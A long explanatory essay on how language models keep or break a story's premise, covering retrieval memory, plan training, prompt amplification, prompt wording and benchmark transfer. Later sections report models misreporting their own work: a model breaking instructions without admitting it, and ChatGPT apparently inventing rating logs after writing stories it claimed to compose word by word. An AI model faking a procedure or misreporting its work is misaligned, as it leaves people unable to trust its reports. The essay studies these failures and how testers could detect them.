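In the paper's main example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. The record of the world now lists the key in the book, while the record of Leo's beliefs still lists it in the drawer. If a memory system stored only the key's latest location, the model might have Leo walk straight to the book.

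The Harrow Ferry premise depends on this distinction. If Leo tells a visitor that the key is in the drawer, he is mistaken and the premise still holds, but if Mara says the same thing, she is lying. A model or judge can't tell the difference without a record of what each character believes. NSTAgent's character entries can include what a person knows, but they don't separate it from other details about that person.

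NarraWorld is also designed to retrieve more than the records that resemble the current scene. Before the system searches its memory, a planner reads a short preview of the records and identifies what the next passage depends on. When GPT-5 wrote stories for an adapted version of ConStory-Bench, removing this step raised the number of error types from 0.185 to 0.315 per 10,000 words. Such a planner might retrieve the rule about lying for a scene about a stolen boat, even if the request never mentions lies.

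On the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.200 when it received the complete story so far instead of selected records, so NarraWorld had only a small advantage over supplying the whole story. Human readers found almost as many errors with NarraWorld (0.095) as with the complete story (0.096). GPT-5 scored 1.350 when it received only an outline, a summary and the last passage. These figures aren't comparable with Wan and Chen's because Wan and Chen gave the judge different instructions.

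Another experiment did include a score for following the prompt. GPT-5 developed each of five story openings into 14 chapters totalling at least 40,000 words, and did this three times. A judge scored 16 qualities, one of which was "Faithful to Writing Prompt":

| What GPT-5 received about earlier chapters | Faithfulness score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The last chapter and NarraWorld's selected records | 95.09 |
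| All earlier chapters | 93.42 |
| The last chapter only | 79.53 |

In all three conditions, the prompt for every chapter included the opening and the outline, but repeating them did not prevent a loss of about 14 points when the model lacked most of the story. This makes sense for a premise whose effects build up. In a story where lying is impossible, for example, a model writing chapter nine may keep to the premise better if its input includes the four-minute trials from chapter two as well as the rule.

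The evidence is weaker than the 14-point gap suggests. The judge gave all 16 scores together, and stories written with only the last chapter scored badly on most of them, so a poor overall impression could have lowered the faithfulness score too. The final score averages 14 judgements of single chapters and one of the whole story, which the judge read only as a summary that could easily have left out the clerk's lie. The 1.67-point lead over the complete text is too small to mean much with only five openings.

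### Training a model to plan the next chapter

A developer can also train a model to make better use of information it already receives. The 2018 fusion model was an early attempt. Gurung and Lapata's newer method trains the planning separately from the writing, rewarding plans that make a book's real next chapter more predictable.

The data came from 30 books published in 2024 or later. For each chapter, the model received a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to be written. It reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan. An untrained copy of the same model then wrote the chapter from the plan and the same material.

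The plan adds no outside information, so any improvement comes from working out more from what was already there. People with jobs in creative writing compared the chapters, and these are the estimated chances that they would prefer one version overall, for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Comparison | Chance of preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Untrained plan against no plan | 66.7% |
| Trained plan against no plan | 76.5% |
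| Trained plan against untrained plan | 64.7% |
| Training directly on the chapters against no training | 15.0% |

Even an untrained plan seems to help. But each figure comes mainly from about 20 judgements, so the differences between the first three are uncertain. Training directly on the chapters clearly failed, as the model became very repetitive. Gurung and Lapata blame overfitting, which is plausible with only 1,004 training chapters. Training on more novels doesn't fully solve the problem either. Pageshift Entertainment started from a base model to avoid assistant habits, but the resulting model still followed its own plans poorly.

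Trained plans lowered the perplexity of the real chapter by 1.68% for science fiction and 0.60% for historical fiction. The drop may be larger for science fiction because unusual worlds leave more to work out. But the test set contained only four books, so the gap could just as well come from differences between individual books.

The raters judged plot, characters, creativity, development and language. Nobody measured whether the chapters kept their book's premise, and the reward may not strongly encourage this. The reward is based on perplexity, so a plan that correctly lists the characters in the next scene might score higher than one that includes a rule affecting a single line of dialogue.

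### Amplifying the prompt word by word

A program can also increase a prompt's influence while the model is writing, without changing the prompt or training the model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a technique from image generation to do this. For every word, the program runs the model twice, once with the prompt and the story so far and once with the story alone. It then favours words that the prompt has made more likely:

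log P_new(w) = log P(w | story) + γ · [log P(w | prompt, story) − log P(w | story)].

The program rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The term in square brackets is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and a single word. With γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, with γ = 1 the model writes as usual, and values above 1 strengthen the prompt's effect.

Suppose the constable asks the clerk whether he took the money. These invented figures show how the clerk's answer might begin:

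| First word | Without the premise | With the premise (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 90% | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| "Yes" | 10% | 40% | 62% | 38% |
| "Lying" | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 60% |

At γ = 1.5, the clerk usually confesses. At γ = 3, his most likely first word is "Lying", perhaps as the start of a statement that lying is impossible in Harrow Ferry. This happens because the premise makes the word 100 times more likely, and the formula cubes that ratio. One safeguard is to consider only words that already have a reasonable probability with the prompt, which would exclude "Lying".

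Sanchez and colleagues give a real example of the same tendency. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", they list the words that the method favours most at each step, and "dragon" and its variants appear repeatedly. Amplifying a prompt can therefore make a story mention its premise more often without giving the premise a larger role in the story.

The formula also helps show why a model fails. If the model gives a word the same probability with and without the prompt, the part in brackets is zero and no value of γ changes anything. For example, if a constable reaches for his fingerprint powder and the premise has no effect on the probability of "powder", the model hasn't connected a town without lies to the way police would work there, which amplification can't fix. If amplification gets the clerk to confess, the premise was already shifting the model's probabilities in the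 right direction, but too weakly.

*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) applies the same idea, under the name context-aware decoding, to text that conflicts with what a model learned in training. Its setting α equals γ − 1. Unusual premises create much the same conflict, so this work may be the closest to the problem of a model that keeps treating unicorns as legendary.

The control prompt would be a better comparison for the Harrow Ferry prompt than an empty prompt, because it differs only in lacking the premise. Comparing with an empty prompt would amplify the brass bell and the departure along with the premise. *PromptCD* (2026) goes further and compares a prompt that encourages some behaviour with one that discourages it. For Harrow Ferry, the second prompt could describe a town where people lie as often as anywhere else.

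Sanchez and colleagues tried this kind of comparison with GPT4All, a small chatbot from 2023, using its default instruction and an edited one that asked, for example, for a sad response. In blind votes, people thought the amplified answers followed the edited instruction better 75% of the time at γ = 3. The answers stayed as relevant to the user's question as before, but became less relevant at γ = 4 and above. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also found that amplification helped models follow the standing instructions that developers give to chatbots.

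Both results concern following instructions, so they are closer to premise adherence than consistency scores are. But keeping a sad tone in a short answer is much easier than keeping a premise through a novel, and the best value of γ may differ between the two. On programming tasks, values above 1.5 generally made results worse.

*Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) tests a related method on very short stories with several requirements, such as a curious child and a small village. The method handles each requirement separately and favours stories that are probable under all of them. The paper measures adherence by the stories' perplexity under another model, which is indirect at best. Checking whether each story contained a child would have been more convincing.

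Amplification roughly doubles the computation because the model has to process everything twice (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, 2025). It also reduces variety. In one test by Sanchez and colleagues, the average entropy of the next word fell from 5.4 to 4.7.

Another problem, described in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), is that the adjustment applies even where the added context doesn't help, and changing one word can change the rest of the text. The paper's method ignores the context at those points. In fiction, it would be safer to drop only the adjustment and keep the full prompt, since a premise that hardly affects one sentence may determine the next.

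Developers haven't widely adopted the technique for running language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (May 2026), which builds it into training instead. Writers who use a commercial chatbot usually can't add it themselves because, like prompt ranking, it needs the model's token probabilities. They can still paste the premise in again before each chapter.

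## What fiction tests show about fluency and instruction following

If a writer has to paste the premise in again before every chapter, the prose in between can be perfectly fluent and still break it. Failures like this suggest a general claim: fluent prose is evidence that a model predicts the next word well, while following an instruction through a long text is a separate ability. In steps, the argument is:

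1. Models write fluent stories that ignore, weaken or lose their premise.
2. Models become fluent by learning to predict the next word, mostly from nearby words.
3. A premise decides few words, so getting them wrong barely raises the average error, as the perplexity calculation showed.
4. A model can therefore predict text very well and still get wrong the words that its premise decides.
5. So fluency is poor evidence of premise adherence, and the two are separate abilities.

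The evidence for the first step is strong for models up to about 2024, but much weaker for recent models writing 500-word stories, which pass coarse checks almost every time.

The fourth step holds only for imperfect predictors. A perfect predictor of human-written Harrow Ferry stories would have the clerk confess about as often as human writers do, because it would predict "yes" as accurately as any other word. As models have less left to gain from predicting commas and common phrases, more of their improvement has to come from words that depend on distant text. The gap between fluency and adherence should therefore narrow as prediction improves, even without training on instructions.

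A single fluent story in which townspeople lie, contrary to its premise, is enough to show that fluency doesn't guarantee adherence to a premise. Showing that fluency and adherence are separate abilities takes more evidence, such as badly written stories that keep their premise, or a change that improves one ability without affecting the other.

There is some evidence of both. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gave two small models simple bans, such as writing without commas. Llama 3.1 8B followed the bans 94% of the time on average and Qwen 2.5 7B 96%, but the quality of their answers collapsed even when they did. Llama avoided colons only 66% of the time because its habit of writing headings like "Step 1:" overrode the instruction, much as happens with the discovery plot.

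*Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) tested beam search, which explores several continuations at once to find text to which the model assigns a higher overall probability. Beam search didn't help a 1-billion-parameter Llama model meet its requirements. On single-sentence tasks, the model's first answer was right only 4% of the time. However, beam search doesn't improve a model's predictions, and a better predictor might well have done better.

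Instruction following may not be a single ability either. In the same paper, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at including required words but couldn't reliably count characters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 15 models on 36 types of requirement. With each added requirement, models lost twice as much of their original success rate on structural requirements as on word-choice requirements. The paper attributes this to a gap between understanding a requirement and maintaining it, since some requirements need tracking throughout the answer. A premise about lying surely needs tracking throughout a story too.

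A model can meet one requirement and still fail a similar one. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.33 between Llama 3.1 8B's success at using a given tone and its success at using positive language.

### When a prompt fails

A model that breaks a premise under one prompt may keep it under another. Arram Sabeti, an early GPT-3 user, made this point in a 2020 blog post, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. He made up a title and an author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and put one of four introductory lines above them. He collected five story openings for each line, leaving out 4 of GPT-3's 24 outputs because they were something other than a story, such as a copyright notice.

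He expected the line about an award-winning story to produce the best writing, and thought it did. In one opening it produced, crowds gather to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". He expected the least from the fourth line. One of its openings has children finding black things moving in the ground, and their parents calling in scientists, who explain that these are cockroaches.

Sabeti judged quality by eye, and he knew which line had produced which opening. But the title also works as a rough premise, so the openings can be counted another way, by whether they involve anything that comes out of the ground or lives in it:

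| Line above the title | Openings that use the title's idea |
|---|---|
| "Here is an award winning short story:" | 4 of 5 |
| "Here is a short story:" | 1 of 5 |
| "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:" | 3 of 5 |
| "Here is a short story from …" | 1 of 5 |

(Another opening in the last group quotes the title in an epigraph and then complains about Halloween.)

Someone who tried only the second line might conclude that GPT-3 could hardly use a title. The order also differs from Sabeti's order of quality, because the "plz enjoy" openings use the title more often than those from the plain line above them. But the samples are tiny. If the first two lines were equally effective, a split as uneven as four against one would still occur about one time in five. A longer story might also introduce its creatures later.

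More samples help with part of this problem. If a model fails *n* times out of *n*, its true success rate for that prompt is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After five failures, the model could still succeed up to 45% of the time, but after 100 the limit is about 3%. One success can show that a model is able to do something, as long as it isn't explained by luck, as it would be in a flood story where nobody happens to lie.

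Sampling one prompt 100 times tests only one wording. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied both the wording and the subject in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*. They wrote 288 prompts, generated ten answers to each with a version of GPT-3, and had people rate how well the answers fulfilled the prompt, from −2 to 2. Stories about lovers who overcome a monster scored 0.37 with one wording and 1.0 with another. Stories about survivors instead of lovers scored 1.33. Comedies never scored above 0.03, whatever the wording or subject.

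The comedy result is much better evidence of inability than the low score for lovers and monsters. It is also surprising, because the raters considered comedy easy to write. Across all the prompts, how hard people thought a prompt was had almost no relation to how well GPT-3 did (a correlation of −0.15), so failing at something that looks easy doesn't show that a model lacks a basic ability.

A fair rewording of a prompt restates the premise without explaining what follows from it. Suppose a model keeps the Harrow Ferry premise only when the prompt adds "so the clerk will confess as soon as the constable asks". The prompt's writer has then worked out the consequence, when the test was in large part meant to show whether the model could.

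The quality of newer models' fiction still depends on the prompt. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the writer Gwern Branwen gave several models the title "How My Aunt Became Ming the Merciless", which refers to the space emperor in *Flash Gordon*. He called one of GPT-5's default versions "lazy thoughtless garbage", and got a "half-decent" story only after criticism and more advanced prompts. The model evidently could write a better story, but a less patient user would have ended up with the first one, so failures under ordinary prompts matter even when they don't prove inability.

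### Departing from a prompt on purpose

Some apparent failures to follow a prompt may be deliberate. The forum behind WritingPrompts allows writers to depart from a prompt, and keeps stricter prompts in separate categories. In The Cincinnati Review's *The Power of the Prompt*, a writer recalls a workshop where everyone had used the same prompt. Some poets had kept to its rules and others had "bent them as far as they could go", and the writer was pleased that the poems were so different.

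One good test case is Claude Opus 4.5's story about Aunt Vera, who has dementia and believes she is Ming. She points at her care home's staff as if ordering executions, and accepts butter pecan ice cream as tribute. If the title is a premise, the story reduces it to a character's belief, which is one of the failures that Khatun and Brown found. Yet every scene depends on that premise. Branwen thought this story was probably the most acceptable one. He had told Claude to brainstorm and rate ideas before writing, so Claude quite likely chose the dementia deliberately.

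To separate choices from lapses, a tester could ask the model to state the premise and defend the change. The weakness of this test is that a language model can write a plausible defence of almost anything, including a mistake. A better version would have four parts:

1. Before writing, the model states the premise and lists any departures it plans.
2. It writes the story.
3. The tester quotes each passage that breaks the premise, and asks whether the break was deliberate and what it adds.
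4. The tester asks the same questions about lies planted in other stories, which the model believes it wrote.

If the model defends the planted lies as readily as its own, its defences are worthless as evidence. A plan made in advance is stronger evidence. The story itself may also provide some. If a girl in Harrow Ferry wakes up able to lie, her neighbours should be astonished, but nobody notices when the clerk lies.

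Stating the premise before writing also reminds the model of it, so some stories should be written without that step. If a story breaks its premise, a good defence of the story doesn't change that.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that might make such answers more reliable. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a report listing its instructions and whether it had met each one. The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a failure did not reduce the model's reward.

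In one example, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the first three sentences 12, 18 and 12, but as printed they have 11, 19 and 20 words. The report acknowledges that the model missed the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model complied, so the share of failures that went unreported is higher. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of those failures unreported. OpenAI found that most of the unreported failures came from confusion rather than deception. This seriously limits how well a model's reports can reveal broken premises, because a model that doesn't see why fingerprint powder is out of place in Harrow Ferry won't know to report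 it.

### A story written one word at a time

Some instructions concern how to write a story rather than what is in it. In 2026, a ChatGPT user published a challenge based on an instruction of this kind. For every word of a story, the model had to:

1. Think of two candidate words.
2. Rate each from 0 to 100 for how much it sounded like Robert E. Howard, the creator of Conan, and again for Edgar Allan Poe.
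3. Add up the two ratings and keep the word with the higher total.

The model had to repeat this for at least 400 words and keep a log of at least 1,600 ratings. ChatGPT 5.6 produced stories and detailed logs, but its user concluded that it had written each story first and invented the ratings afterwards. In one run, "teaspoons" got 93 for sounding like Howard, while "relics" got 43. Another entry rated "RON'S—HE", which looks like finished text that a program had split in the wrong place. In another user's log, the rejected candidate "null", a common programming marker for a missing value, scored 88 for one of the two authors.

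The stories couldn't have revealed this, because a model could write the same 400 words with or without the procedure. The log is better evidence, but it may be inaccurate because the model wrote it too.

Asking the model whether it had followed the instructions didn't settle the question either. One person had Claude Opus 5 work in batches of 25 words, and its written reasoning covered every word. When asked, Claude said it had chosen the words it wanted and made up weaker alternatives to them. The person didn't believe this, because Claude had complained throughout about the words the procedure forced it to use.

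A program could enforce the procedure by asking the model for two candidate words, requesting the ratings separately and adding them itself. This would produce a genuine word-by-word story, but it would no longer test whether the model follows the procedure unaided. To check an existing log, a tester could show a fresh copy of the model the story up to a given word, with both candidates in random order, and ask for new ratings. If the original winner scored higher only about half the time, there would be strong reason to doubt the log. Frequent agreement would be weaker evidence that the log is real, because the model could have invented sensible ratings.

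These experiments come from a few people and don't show how often models fake a procedure, but they do show a limit of fiction tests. A reader can check whether anyone lies in Harrow Ferry, because that premise is about the story. If the prompt also says "decide who took the money before you write the first chapter", even a perfectly consistent mystery doesn't prove that the model decided beforehand.

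### Does fiction predict other tasks?

A model that keeps the Harrow Ferry premise for 9,000 words might also follow a client's instructions through a long contract, but the available evidence is indirect. No published study seems to have correlated premise adherence in stories with scores on other instruction-following tests.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). A model with a high adherence score would therefore probably do well on other benchmarks too.

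However, much of that correlation may come from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 will lose to Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test. A partial correlation removes the part that general capability explains:

r = (r_AB − r_AG · r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²)).

Suppose scores on tests of story adherence and contract drafting correlate at 0.73, and each correlates with general capability at 0.85. The partial correlation between the two tests, controlling for general capability, is then only 0.03. The story test would identify the stronger models but add almost nothing to a general ranking.

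The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Hou and colleagues scored 17 models on creative writing and logical reasoning. Their published averages give a correlation of 0.62 across all the models, 0.72 among the seven largest, and −0.43 among the ten that people can run on their own hardware. The groups are small and the scores measure creativity, so these correlations don't estimate the one for premise adherence. But they show why a study of transfer should compare models of similar strength.

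Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have one deep ability that improves performance on every task, or developers may be working separately on many abilities at once. A single dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores, which fits both explanations. But a weaker second dimension separates Claude models, which were good at acting as agents and less good at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence for the second explanation. If that is right, how well a model keeps to a story's premise would predict how well it drafts contracts only as far as developers had trained models for both.

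*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a rough analysis, included a story test among the 27 benchmarks it grouped by how similarly models performed on them. That test, Mazur's writing benchmark, was grouped with tests of factual accuracy and online research, and separately from the coding and agent tests. The analysis suggests that the benchmark's ten required elements may explain this, since they reward accuracy more than style. But many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, and Mazur's score combines adherence with craft.

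*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 58 new requirements that a program can check and that have nothing to do with fiction. Most models had overfitted to the small set of requirements in existing benchmarks and did poorly on the new ones. If skill at one set of checkable requirements doesn't carry over to another, we shouldn't assume that skill at keeping a fictional premise carries over to contracts. Reinforcement learning on checkable requirements improved the results significantly, so the weakness comes at least partly from training.

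The leading models of late 2026 also appear to have no published scores for premise adherence. The closest results either cover earlier or smaller models or measure which story a judge prefers.

Human baselines are scarce as well. For *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), five creative writing students and 12 models wrote stories from the same prompt, and ten other students graded them. According to *The Unlikely Duel* (2024), GPT-4 got the highest overall rating in that study. Humans came first only for creativity. The graded item closest to premise adherence was perhaps how well a story handled the epic genre the prompt required, and eight models scored higher than the students on it. But genre is only one requirement, and five volunteers writing from one prompt are a very small baseline.

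In *StoryAlign* (2026), annotators confirmed the human story as the best of four for 509 of 600 prompts. This seems to favour human writers, but the researchers had already assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators only to verify it. They also compared the stories on quality, not on how well they followed the prompt.

People also forget things, especially in long stories, so for a proper baseline researchers would give people and models the same premise and length limit, then mark their stories blind with the same checklist. If students broke the Harrow Ferry premise in one story out of twelve, a model that broke it in one out of twenty would be doing better.
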